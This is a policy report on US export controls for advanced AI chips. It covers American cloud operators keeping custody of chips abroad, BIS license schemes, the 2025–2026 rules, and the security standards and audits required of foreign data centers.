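# American cloud operators abroad as a safeguard for exported AI chips

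## The chips, the operator and the host country

Under operator custody, the United States allows the export of advanced AI chips on condition that an American cloud company keeps day-to-day control of them in a data center abroad. Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet, and the largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The land, building and power supply may belong to others. The US government relies on the operator to guard the chips, decide who can use them, and take responsibility if something goes wrong.

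Training and running large AI models takes thousands of chips at once, and American companies design most of the best ones. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) put Nvidia's share of the market for data center AI chips at about 90 percent. That gives the US government some influence over where the chips go. Many governments want the chips in their own countries, and American companies also have reason to build abroad, because some countries can supply land, capital and electricity faster than the United States can.

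The idea of using American companies as a check on exported chips took shape in the Biden administration. Officials had spent months negotiating chip licenses for a single Emirati company, G42, and wanted a less laborious process. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), they "sought to use American cloud providers as gatekeepers". The Commerce Department never enforced the resulting regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, but current rules still favor American operators.

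### What a data center consists of, and who owns the parts

A data center is an industrial building full of computers and the machinery that keeps them running. The chips sit on boards inside servers, the servers sit in racks, and network switches join the racks into a cluster that can work on one task. The site also has transformers, batteries, diesel generators, cooling equipment, fiber connections, fences, cameras and guards. In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Pilz and Heim took 20 megawatts as the size of a typical new data center, enough power for about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They estimated that building one costs $100 million to $200 million, excluding the servers.

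Control software admits users, divides the machines among them and keeps the logs, so whoever runs it decides who can use the chips. Customers usually own neither the building nor the hardware, and Pilz and Heim observe that they often do not know where either is. Even among the companies that build the most advanced models, most do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

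So "whose data center is it?" can have several correct answers. Three arrangements matter for exported chips.

| Part of the site | American company owns and runs the site | American company rents the building | Local company buys American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | American company | Local landlord | Local company or its landlord |
| Electricity | Usually a local utility | Local utility, through the landlord | Local utility |
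| Cooling, backup power, guards | American company and its contractors | Mostly the landlord | Local company or its landlord |
| Servers and chips | American company | American company | Local company |
| Work on the servers | American company's staff | American company's staff, sometimes the landlord's | Local company's staff |
| Control software and choice of customers | American company | American company | Local company |

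Operator custody covers the first two arrangements but not the third. Renting space in a data center is called colocation. The landlord supplies power, cooling, connectivity and security, and tenants bring their own machines. Pilz and Heim thought that the large cloud companies relied almost exclusively on their own buildings, but an industry expert told them that Microsoft frequently used colocation when it expanded into new regions. This matters here because exported chips go to new regions. In a colocation building, the landlord's guards control the door, and the landlord may also do some of the hardware maintenance.

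An American company can run a data center abroad without controlling the chips inside it. Equinix, a US colocation company, opened its fourth facility in the United Arab Emirates in 2024. A tenant there may own its servers and run them as it pleases within its lease and the law, so an export official can learn very little about who is using the chips from the nationality of the data center's operator.

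### Export controls in brief

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US export rules for chips. The rules apply when a chip leaves the United States, and they still apply when someone ships it from one foreign country to another or when it changes hands inside a foreign country. Some of these transactions need an export license, which is government permission that may carry conditions. Whether a license is needed depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

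BIS 's controls measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. In October 2023, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, BIS set the threshold for its strictest category at 4,800, with a lower threshold of 1,600 for chips that meet a further condition. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the higher threshold.

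BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), advanced chips already needed a license for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and since November 19, 2026 they also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in these five countries, meaning the physical movement of chips to a forbidden place or user. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from the requirement in the five countries if the exporter files reports.

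A license requirement is not a ban. BIS may review applications case by case, or it may start from a presumption of denial, and the difference can decide the matter. In January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review for some chips bound for China with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, provided that the applicant meets certain conditions. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that want such chips in third countries. The address on the crate, in other words, is only part of what BIS looks at; it also asks who owns the recipient. (Readers of the November rule will find "SI", for "Super Intelligence", wherever they expect "AI". An executive order changed the vocabulary.)

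### Four things that can go wrong

The most obvious risk is that the chips are stolen or resold. One person can carry a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, enough to fill almost nine of the typical data centers described above if all were H100s. She also lists three shipments that journalists uncovered, for which Chinese buyers paid between $103 million and $230 million. Each was worth more than BIS's entire annual enforcement budget of $57 million. The estimate of 140,000 chips could be much too high or too low because smugglers hide their trade, but the three shipments alone show that the business is large and organized.

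A barred customer can also leave the chips where they are and use them over a network. This was legal for years. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company that needed a license to buy a single H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in a third country. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s, which is a twentieth of a typical site.

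Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, can also be stolen. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told the publication Transformer in late 2024 that weights would be "significantly harder to adequately secure" abroad. Konstantin Pilz, the data center researcher, agreed, partly because American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there. These are expert judgments, and nobody has measured the difference, but the reasoning is reasonable. A host government can put pressure on local staff, landlords and network carriers in ways that it could not in Virginia.

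Finally, the host government may seize the whole site, since it controls the police, the courts and usually the electricity supply. It also has leverage short of seizure. Pilz pointed out that the country that houses the computing power gains influence over safety rules, copyright policy and who may use the chips.

A careful operator can guard against the first three dangers by locking the racks, investigating its customers and encrypting the weights. Those precautions help much less against the fourth, a host government that has decided to seize the building, and the operator's honesty does not help at all.

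### Why an American company is easier to punish

The case for custody is fundamentally legal. States usually claim authority over what happens on their territory, so a data center in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law. But under the nationality principle in international law, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the operator of a foreign data center as a "jurisdictional hook", meaning that if the operator is American, the US government has a legal basis for giving orders about machines in another country.

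The US government can also punish an American cloud company that disobeys those orders, because the company keeps its executives, bank accounts and much of its business within reach of American courts. It cannot move them all abroad over one bad contract. A foreign buyer, by contrast, may have nothing to lose in the United States. Under the November rule, foreign offenders can face temporary export bans and placement on the Entity List, a register of parties that American exporters may not freely supply. These penalties cut off future chips but do not recover those already delivered. They are least effective against a shell company, which can close once it has obtained the chips. Egan recounts how Huawei used one to obtain more than 2.9 million advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

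An established foreign company that wants the next generation of chips also has a great deal to lose from being put on the Entity List, so the contrast with American operators is limited. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment in exchange for access to Nvidia's chips. It did so as a foreign buyer under negotiation, and no American court was needed. The threat of punishment also depends on the chance of discovery, for American companies as well as foreign ones, and an agency with the budget mentioned above will not discover every violation.

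Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and identified the operator of each. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of investment value was 56 percent. The researchers then used investment as a proxy for computing power. If 54 percent of the world's capacity is in the United States, and American companies operate 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, the US government has some legal claim over about 76 percent of the world's capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

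The 76 percent figure is best read as a rough estimate of where Washington could assert authority. It does not measure how many chips American companies hold, because the study counts as an operator any company that runs the facility or provides cloud services there, a broader definition than custody requires. Equinix, for example, is on its starting list. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals of 2025. More than a third of the investment had no identifiable operator, so the American share may be higher than 76 percent, but thin reporting on Chinese projects biases the figure upward.

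Authority also does not guarantee control. The host country has its own claim to the same building, and the customers' governments may have claims to the data. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether any of these claims has practical effect depends on enforcement power, international agreements and the company's cooperation. If the American and host governments give the operator contradictory orders, it will have to break one country's law.

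### A company or a device

Custody relies on a company under US law, whereas chip-level safeguards are checks or limits in the chip, its firmware or its supporting software. In attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity and the state of its software. Location verification uses the speed of the chip's replies to distant servers to estimate where it is. On-chip licensing makes the chip slow down or stop if it lacks a signed, time-limited authorization.

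Safeguards built into chips and custody by an American operator have nearly opposite weaknesses. A chip's safeguards can't detect whether the startup paying to use it is a front for a company in Shenzhen. An operator can investigate this, and has a strong legal reason to, because a court can fine it. But most of what the US government knows about a site under custody comes from the operator, which would face the penalty for any violation there.

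Signed messages from the chips can be useful even when the cloud operator is trusted. They may add little if a company such as Microsoft or Amazon knows where its servers are and has every reason to keep them there, because the company could confirm the location by phone. But trust in a company's lawyers and headquarters does not automatically extend to a technician on the night shift, a landlord's guards or a customer with forged papers. It is also not much help if the company loses control of the building.

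## Which companies may receive chips, and how far nationality counts

Since October 2024 BIS has issued three schemes that let some companies receive advanced chips abroad without a license for each shipment. The earliest gave American applicants no special status, but eligibility under the latest, which covers five countries, depends almost entirely on whether a company is headquartered in the United States.

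### Approval site by site

BIS created the Data Center Validated End User program on October 2, 2024. A validated end user, or VEU, is a company the government has approved in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without applying for a license each time. BIS already ran a similar program for companies in India and China. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2024), the data center version covered nearly any controlled item a data center needs, but not military items or goods under missile-technology or crime-control restrictions. Companies could use it in countries where advanced chips required a license, except the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5.

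The application required a company to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and to disclose its dealings with anyone on the main US sanctions and export blacklists. For each site, the company had to describe the physical security, the rules on which employees could reach the machines, the network and the firms that serviced it. It also had to estimate how much computing power each intended use would take. An inspector can later compare that estimate with the logs and ask, for example, why a customer that said it needed 500 chips for medical imaging is using 5,000.

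The file then went to the End-User Review Committee, which includes the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The committee looked at the applicant's record on export controls, its relationships with other companies and its willingness to admit American inspectors. It also considered whether the host country had given the US government assurances about safe and secure use of the chips. BIS wrote that the applicant's "national government" would have to approach the Commerce and State Departments about these assurances. That wording fits a local company better than an American one, because an American company's national government is the one asking for the assurances.

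If the committee agreed, BIS sent the company a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions. BIS said these conditions could include security measures, inspections, a ban on access for people who work for blacklisted companies, and a limit on the computing power the site could supply to "entities or countries of concern". Exporters had to get a certification from the company before the first shipment, and the company had to report to BIS twice a year.

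BIS approved a company only for particular locations. The company could move chips within the country only to another of its own authorized sites, so an operator that outgrew its building could not move the servers to a new one until BIS had approved that site too. This made the program slow and gave the host government a chance to hold up the whole application. But officials who followed the procedure would have learned a good deal about the building, the staff and the customers before any chips arrived.

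### Universal and national status

Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reorganized the program around nationality. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on January 15, 2025, and divided data center VEUs into two classes. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain close allies could seek Universal VEU (UVEU) status, which covered many countries at once. Other companies could seek National VEU (NVEU) status, which covered one country.

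An NVEU also needed a formal arrangement between its government and the United States. If either government withdrew, BIS could revoke the company's status and stop UVEUs from operating in that country, so American companies still depended partly on diplomacy. They also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one, and BIS could require a license or add conditions.

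The Bureau of Industry and Security's detailed requirements for both classes held American, allied and other companies to the same security standard, and an outside assessor had to attest to their compliance every year. American companies were allowed to build in more places but were still subject to the audit.

BIS also limited how much of its computing power a UVEU could send abroad. Summaries of these limits differ, and it is easy to come away thinking that American companies faced a 50 percent limit while allied companies faced limits of 25 and 7 percent. In fact American companies faced all three. The wording is as follows, with the legal references removed:

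- A UVEU from any listed country could put no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the listed countries.
- The same UVEU could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the list.
- A UVEU with US headquarters could put no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

Another clause shows that the United States counts as one of the "listed countries", which was the only point in doubt. That clause barred VEUs from training the most advanced AI models outside the listed countries without special authorization. If the United States were not on the list, American companies would have needed permission to train such models at home.

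Suppose an American cloud company owns a million H100s. It keeps 560,000 in the United States and 230,000 in Germany and Japan, which are both on the list. The other 210,000 are in unlisted countries: 65,000 in Malaysia, 70,000 in India and 75,000 in Brazil.

| Limit | Most chips allowed | Chips in the invented fleet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% outside the United States | 500,000 | 440,000 | Within the limit |
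| 25% outside the listed countries | 250,000 | 210,000 | Within the limit |
| 7% in any one unlisted country | 70,000 | 75,000 in Brazil | 5,000 over |

To comply, the company could move 5,000 chips out of Brazil or buy about 71,400 more for a site in Texas. The purchase would bring its total to roughly 1,071,400, of which 75,000 is 7 percent. A Japanese company with the same fleet would face the same 7 percent limit in Brazil, but the 50 percent limit would not apply to it, so it could move all of its American chips to Japan.

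These percentage limits suit very large companies. To fill one typical site of 16,000 H100s in an unlisted country, a UVEU needed about 229,000 chips in total (16,000 ÷ 0.07). A company with 40,000 chips could put only 2,800 in Brazil, too few to justify building there. A company that used its full 7 percent in each of Brazil, India and Malaysia would reach only 21 percent, so it would have to build in a fourth unlisted country to use its full 25 percent.

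BIS counted the chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so an operator that leased its chips from an unrelated finance company might have kept them out of the calculation, at least on a literal reading.

Unlike a nationality test, the 7 percent limit reduces the damage if custody fails. A host government that seized every site the invented company had in one unlisted country would get at most 70,000 of the company's million chips. That is still more than four typical data centers hold, but the company and its customers would keep most of the fleet. However, the limit applies to each company separately, so five such companies could together place 350,000 chips in the same country, within reach of the same police force.

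### Eighteen months without enforcement

None of these limits took practical effect. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule and until January 15, 2026 to comply with the rest, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule's text, including the 50, 25 and 7 percent limits, was still in the federal regulations in August 2026.

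Because some parts of the rule had repeated or reinforced older guidance, this left what Morrison Foerster describes as a "lack of clarity" about whether those parts still held. One important part concerned a requirement in place since November 2023. Exporters needed a license to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the subsidiary was somewhere else. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that this requirement still applied. A supplier therefore needs a license to sell advanced chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing, whatever the rules for Malaysia are.

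So nationality was already a reason for suspicion. But the idea that a company from a trusted country could earn general permission to build abroad by passing an audit had lapsed.

In March 2026 reporters described a draft replacement with tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 chips. Two hundred thousand H100s would be enough for about twelve typical data centers. BIS did not include these tiers among the changes it announced in November. A size test has a good deal in its favor, since nobody can train a leading model on a few hundred chips, and officials would have more time for the orders that matter. Its obvious weakness is that a buyer can divide a large order among several companies. Officials would then have to study corporate structure again to find out who owned those companies.

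### The American exclusion of November 2026

The November rule's license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is based on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's finding about diversion risk, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

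According to BIS's summary of the rule, the new license is not required if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and reports are filed. Morrison Foerster specifies that the exporter, reexporter or transferor (whoever ships the chips or hands them over) must file the reports. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, from an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), adds that the reports are monthly and that the first were due on December 1, 2026.

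The conditions in BIS's summary do not include an audited security standard, host-government assurances, site approval or a limit on the share of a company's chips that may go to one country. On these terms, the exclusion depends on nationality and paperwork. Morrison Foerster calls the American recipients "qualifying", but its overview of the rule attaches the same two conditions to that word, not stricter ones.

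The exclusion gave American companies little they didn't already have. BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so they and their foreign competitors could already send chips to Malaysia without a license. The November rule took that freedom away from the competitors and let American companies keep it, subject to a reporting requirement. BIS could have made the exclusion conditional on a security standard already in its regulations, which included annual assessments. American companies with good security would have had little trouble accepting that condition, since they would otherwise have had to apply for licenses.

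The privilege for American companies is also limited. An American company still needs a license to send advanced chips to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and BIS can attach security conditions to that license. The groups can change, and BIS reclassified the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. In countries that are neither in those groups nor among the five, BIS now generally requires no license based on destination, so a foreign buyer with no Chinese parent can receive chips there on much the same terms as an American one. An American operator in Singapore is still subject to the rule's separate restriction on renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

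The status of the Data Center VEU program is less clear. BIS created it in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, so rescinding that rule would not by itself abolish the program. BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the program, although the rule does amend part 748 of the export regulations, where the program was located. Gayed reports in one place that BIS removed the program's "framework" from section 748.15, and elsewhere that it removed the "caps". The caps came with the Diffusion Rule, and BIS could delete them while keeping the older procedure of applications and site approvals. Gayed's statement about the framework is more specific because it cites the section, and it suggests that the whole program is gone, but an investment newsletter is weak evidence on a point of law. A company that hopes to use the program should check the current text of section 748.15 before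 spending money on an application.

### What makes an operator American

A company can be American in several senses. Its headquarters or ultimate parent may be in the United States, or most of its shareholders may be American. The staff who run its data center may also be American, although abroad most usually are not. Microsoft and Amazon are American by both headquarters and parent, and the nationality of their shareholders needs little scrutiny, but smaller and newer companies are harder to classify.

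A hypothetical cloud company has its headquarters in Austin, Texas, but an investment fund in Abu Dhabi owns 60 percent of it. The company rents a building in Malaysia from a local landlord, whose technicians replace its failed servers. Are the chips in that building in American custody?

The Austin company probably counts as American for the purposes of the November exclusion. BIS's summary covers companies that have a US headquarters *or* a US ultimate parent. The company has a US headquarters, so it does not seem to matter whether the fund counts as its parent. The landlord and technicians do not affect the result either. If the majority owner were in Beijing, the older license requirement for companies with Chinese parents would apply despite the American headquarters. BIS has no equivalent rule for owners in Abu Dhabi, or for most other foreign owners.

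The earlier schemes would have revealed more of this. Under the October 2024 scheme, the company would have had to describe its customers, its service providers and employees' access to the machines. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would have had to vet anyone with unescorted access to the building, including the landlord's technicians. It would also have had to pass a test of foreign ownership, control or influence, which BIS borrowed from the manual for contractors that handle classified information. Reviewers would have considered the company's finances, its leaders' ties to foreign governments and its record on technology transfer.

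BIS aimed even that test at influence from Macau and D:5 countries, so the fund in Abu Dhabi would not have failed it merely for being foreign. BIS treated Chinese money much more strictly. A VEU had to report Chinese shareholdings and loans, and even a company listed on an American or allied stock exchange could leave out only those below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For any company worth more than $100 million, the lower figure was $1 million. A Chinese investor could exceed that with a few thousand shares of a large American technology company, and the company might have no way of knowing.

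The Austin company's US headquarters keeps it within reach of American courts, which is useful. But officials can't tell from the headquarters' location whether the landlord's technicians are honest, who else has a key, or whether the majority owner can persuade the management to accept a customer it would otherwise refuse. They could learn some of this by asking, as BIS proposed to do in 2024.

### Nationality as a stand-in for trustworthiness

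Defenders of a headquarters test can argue that it saves staff time. BIS has a small budget, and a full review of one data center occupies officials from four departments, while checking the headquarters of a well-known cloud company takes minutes. If most American operators are trustworthy, or at least sufficiently afraid of prosecution, BIS can exempt them and spend its time on buyers it knows less about. The exemption also spares American companies from waiting while the host government negotiates assurances with Washington, which may be a considerable benefit if that government is slow or wants something in return.

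For some buyers, the location of a company's headquarters is the right thing to check. The November rule appeared while US policymakers were scrutinizing Megaspeed, which Johnson describes as a Chinese company. Megaspeed reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia's chips, some of which may have gone to China. An exporter who looks only at the delivery address could miss a Chinese parent behind a buyer in Southeast Asia. The November rule also requires exporters and data centers to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

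But suspicion of companies with Chinese parents does not justify suspicion of every company that isn't American. Singapore's government responded to the rule by calling the country a "trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law, and said it did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore has an interest in saying this, but its complaint has some force. A Singaporean company with excellent security, no Chinese investors and a clean record now needs a license to receive advanced chips in Singapore, while the Austin company with the foreign majority owner and the landlord's technicians does not.

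The better argument for treating an American operator in Singapore differently from a Singaporean company is that their motives differ. A company that expects to buy chips from Nvidia for the next ten years has little to gain from selling a few thousand of them to a smuggler, and a great deal to lose. Location is a weaker argument. BIS chose the five countries for their risk of diversion, but an American operator's servers in Singapore pass through the same ports and warehouses as a local company's, and it hires from the same labor market. If the country is the problem, it is hard to see why the American operator's site should be exempt from any check.

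That argument works for Microsoft because Microsoft is large, established and easy to punish, and only the last of these has much to do with being American. As BIS summarizes it, the exclusion has no minimum company size and requires no record of compliance. A company founded in Nevada last month, with one office and no other business, would appear to meet the headquarters test as well as Microsoft does. If its owners resold the chips and disappeared, American courts would have jurisdiction over the company but no one left to punish. Egan describes how Huawei used a shell company to get chips from TSMC, which shows that buyers will go to this kind of trouble. An exporter who suspected such a scheme would have to refuse the sale, and Nvidia might well be wary of a large order from an unknown company in Nevada. But the safeguard would then be the seller's caution, and American nationality would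 only have exempted the buyer from the license review that might have caught the scheme.

A US headquarters is therefore decent evidence that the US government can punish an operator, much weaker evidence that the operator deserves trust, and hardly any evidence that a particular building is secure. BIS could keep the exclusion and also require, for example, a record of compliance, a minimum amount of business in the United States, or the annual security assessment from its Diffusion Rule. The current rule is already in force, but BIS still has time to add such requirements because it is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

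## Security standards and audits

BIS has already written the kind of security standard it left out of the November rule. Its *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* is the fullest published set of requirements for data centers abroad that hold American AI chips. It covers subjects ranging from the company's shareholders to the server room's windows, and an operator had to meet it to gain either kind of VEU status under the Diffusion Rule.

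### Legal force

No operator had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, because BIS abandoned enforcement two days before the first deadline. BIS (2025) had allowed operators eight months beyond that deadline to meet the requirements on building security, cybersecurity and staff, presumably because guards and audits take time to arrange.

The press release did not repeal the regulation, though, so companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury calls "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to determine whether the press release counted as a rule. BIS sent the White House a replacement for the Diffusion Rule in February 2026, aiming for a "more streamlined framework", and withdrew it about two weeks later. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a trade blog, reported the withdrawal but could not explain it.

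The Diffusion Rule added Supplement No. 10 to the regulations, so the supplement almost certainly lost its legal force when BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Some doubt remains because BIS removed "most" of the rule, in Morrison Foerster's words, and kept a few pieces, such as a license exception for chip manufacturing. As of early December 2026, the supplement is best treated as withdrawn, though BIS can still impose any of its requirements as conditions of an individual export license.

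It remains the most specific account of what American officials thought a trustworthy operator should do.

### What the operator had to secure

BIS first required that the company itself, besides passing the test of foreign ownership and influence, have no ties to restricted foreign military and intelligence bodies, including joint research. The operator also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Reviewers could check share registers, loan agreements and purchase records. Those records would expose a careless company, but a company that was secretly a front would have good reason to keep any sign of that out of its share register.

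BIS borrowed its cybersecurity standards from the federal government's own purchasing rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalog of security controls called NIST 800-53, which covers areas such as passwords, backup power and staff screening. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, selects controls from the catalog according to how sensitive the data are. Its strictest selection, FedRAMP High, has about 400 controls and is meant for unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm.

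BIS required operators to be consistent with FedRAMP High but did not require FedRAMP approval. It also named nine controls from the catalog for every site. One requires testers to try to get past the building's physical defenses, and another requires guards at the entrances around the clock. A large American cloud company already follows most of these practices for its federal customers. But a FedRAMP approval covers a defined set of systems, so BIS could not assess a rented building in Malaysia from an approval for data centers in Virginia alone.

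BIS's building rules banned windows in server rooms and applied three sections of a Defense Department manual for rooms that hold classified information. They also required either a roving guard patrol at all hours or perimeter sensors with a response within 15 minutes. An assessor can check walls and windows in an afternoon, and they probably won't change soon afterward. A 15-minute response is reasonable against burglars, since a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and is hard to carry away quickly, but it offers much less protection if the guards are helping them.

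Chips are easier to steal in transit than once they are inside the data center. The operator and the chip supplier had to agree on a shipment security plan, use vetted carriers, record each handover and count the chips on arrival. An auditor can compare the signatures at each stage, but signatures alone don't prove that the chips changed hands. The operator had 30 days to report a theft to BIS, so smugglers could have had the chips running in China before the report was due.

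BIS was vaguest about two of the hardest problems, tampering and seizure. Operators needed "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering", but BIS did not name any. Signed statements from the chips would have qualified, and perhaps numbered seals on the server cases. An auditor can confirm that such a mechanism is switched on and read its alarms, but a tamperer skilled enough to defeat it would set off no alarm. Operators also needed "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", but BIS did not say what these should contain. It did not require a way to disable the chips remotely, for example. An auditor could read the procedures but could hardly test how they would work in a police raid by the host government.

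BIS specifically required operators to have a verifiable method of wiping and disposing of retired chips. An old H100 is still far above the export threshold and would be valuable to a buyer with no legal source of chips. A certificate of destruction normally lists serial numbers, but an auditor who arrives after the chips have been shredded has to trust whoever recorded those numbers.

### Limits on how fast weights can leave

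The most technical requirements concerned the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, which BIS defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Operators had to keep these weights on machines that no other organization used. They also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine the rate at which it needed to send data, and monitor and limit the flow to that rate.

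If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, BIS allowed access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte:

- Six months is about 15.8 million seconds.
- One terabyte divided by 15.8 million seconds is about 63 kilobytes a second.
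- A chatbot that sends each user 50 word fragments a second, at four bytes each, reaches that rate with about 320 users at once.

The limit on interface speed is meant to make copying a model's weights so slow that the model is out of date before a thief finishes. Any popular chatbot far exceeds this limit, so BIS restricted which kinds of interface could be fast rather than banning fast interfaces altogether.

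The calculation depends on the size of the file, which a thief can shrink. Developers often compress weights from 16 bits per number to four, with some loss of quality. A thief who did the same would need to move only a quarter as much data, so the safe rate would fall from 63 kilobytes a second to 16. BIS did not specify which version of the weights an operator should use.

An auditor can inspect the rate settings and traffic records for every interface on the operator's list, but data could leave through one that isn't listed. Someone could also carry the data out, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so rate limits are effective only if people are searched well at the door. A cloud company that rents machines to others may not know which files contain the weights, because they may belong to a customer who has encrypted them.

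BIS has since removed the export classification that defined these models. If it revived the weight rules, it would need a new definition first.

### Who checks, and when

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required applicants to submit their plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff security and incident handling as the first step in an audit. Someone with authority to bind the company also had to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by American officials. In October 2024 BIS had asked every applicant for a list of customers, but after the January 2025 revision it asked only NVEUs. BIS also asked only NVEUs how they could show that the chips had not left the country. An American operator would therefore have given BIS detailed plans for monitoring its customers without having to identify them.

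Once approved, the operator had to keep records for five years and report to BIS every February 1 and August 1 on how many advanced chips it had at each facility. The reports had to include chips it had lost, damaged, moved or resold.

BIS asked for a "complete facility-specific chip accounting", but the clause on installed chips excludes Macau, the D:5 countries "and countries not listed" among the close allies. Read literally, the clause leaves out facilities in places like Malaysia and Brazil, where the count would matter most. Excluding the unlisted countries was probably a drafting error, since a neighboring clause covers the operator's total computing power everywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. But an inspector could not tell from that total how many chips should be in a particular building in Johor.

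The operator also supplied the count. A technician who stole chips on February 2 would have nearly six months before the next report, and a manager involved in the theft could report them as present. BIS could compare the reports with Nvidia's sales records, but those would show only how many chips the operator bought, not how many it still had. Checking that requires an inspection in person, and inspectors can be deceived too. Federal prosecutors in New York alleged in March 2026 that a group smuggling servers to China had set out dummy servers for inspectors to see.

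An inspector can check for missing chips by opening a random sample of servers. Suppose thieves have emptied 20 of the 2,000 servers at a typical site of 16,000 H100s, with eight chips in each server. The 160 missing chips are worth several million dollars. If the inspector opens 60 servers, the chance of finding at least one empty case is about 46 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires opening about 280 servers, which takes 47 hours at ten minutes each. The inspector, not the operator, must choose the servers, and the operator must not know the date in advance.

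### The outside assessor

Once a year, an independent company had to attest that the operator met the NIST requirements. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and had to have completed the certification of at least one FedRAMP High cloud provider. Such assessors examine settings, sample logs, interview staff and try to break in, so their findings are much better evidence than the operator's own assurance.

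BIS required outside attestation only for the NIST controls, not for the twice-yearly chip count, the shipment plan, the seizure procedures or the rate limits on model weights. The NIST catalog includes controls for inventories, visitors and disposal, so an assessor would have learned something about these matters. But nobody independent had to confirm the number of chips that the operator reported to BIS. The assessor would have checked the part of the standard that FedRAMP already had a process for assessing, and BIS itself would have had to check most of the parts written specially for exported chips.

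The operator hires and pays the assessor, as companies do with financial auditors. Under FedRAMP's traditional process, assessors test some of the controls each year and all of them over three years. BIS did not specify whether each annual attestation had to cover everything.

FedRAMP's record against serious attackers is mixed at best. In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read email accounts at 22 organizations, including the account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department contains BIS. They had stolen a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and failed to retire. Microsoft sold FedRAMP-approved services at the time. It learned of the intrusion from the State Department, whose staff had noticed unusual activity in their own mail. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, investigated and concluded in 2024 that the breach was preventable. The breach shows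 that a company with hundreds of audited controls can overlook an old key for years, but a single case can't establish a failure rate, and FedRAMP assessors may have prevented many other breaches.

BIS has used outside testers for a narrower task. Its January 2026 policy on chips bound for China includes testing by an independent laboratory among the conditions for case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). A lab can measure a chip's performance once and the result will stay true, but a data center's security can weaken after it passes an audit, for example if it loses half its guards a month later.

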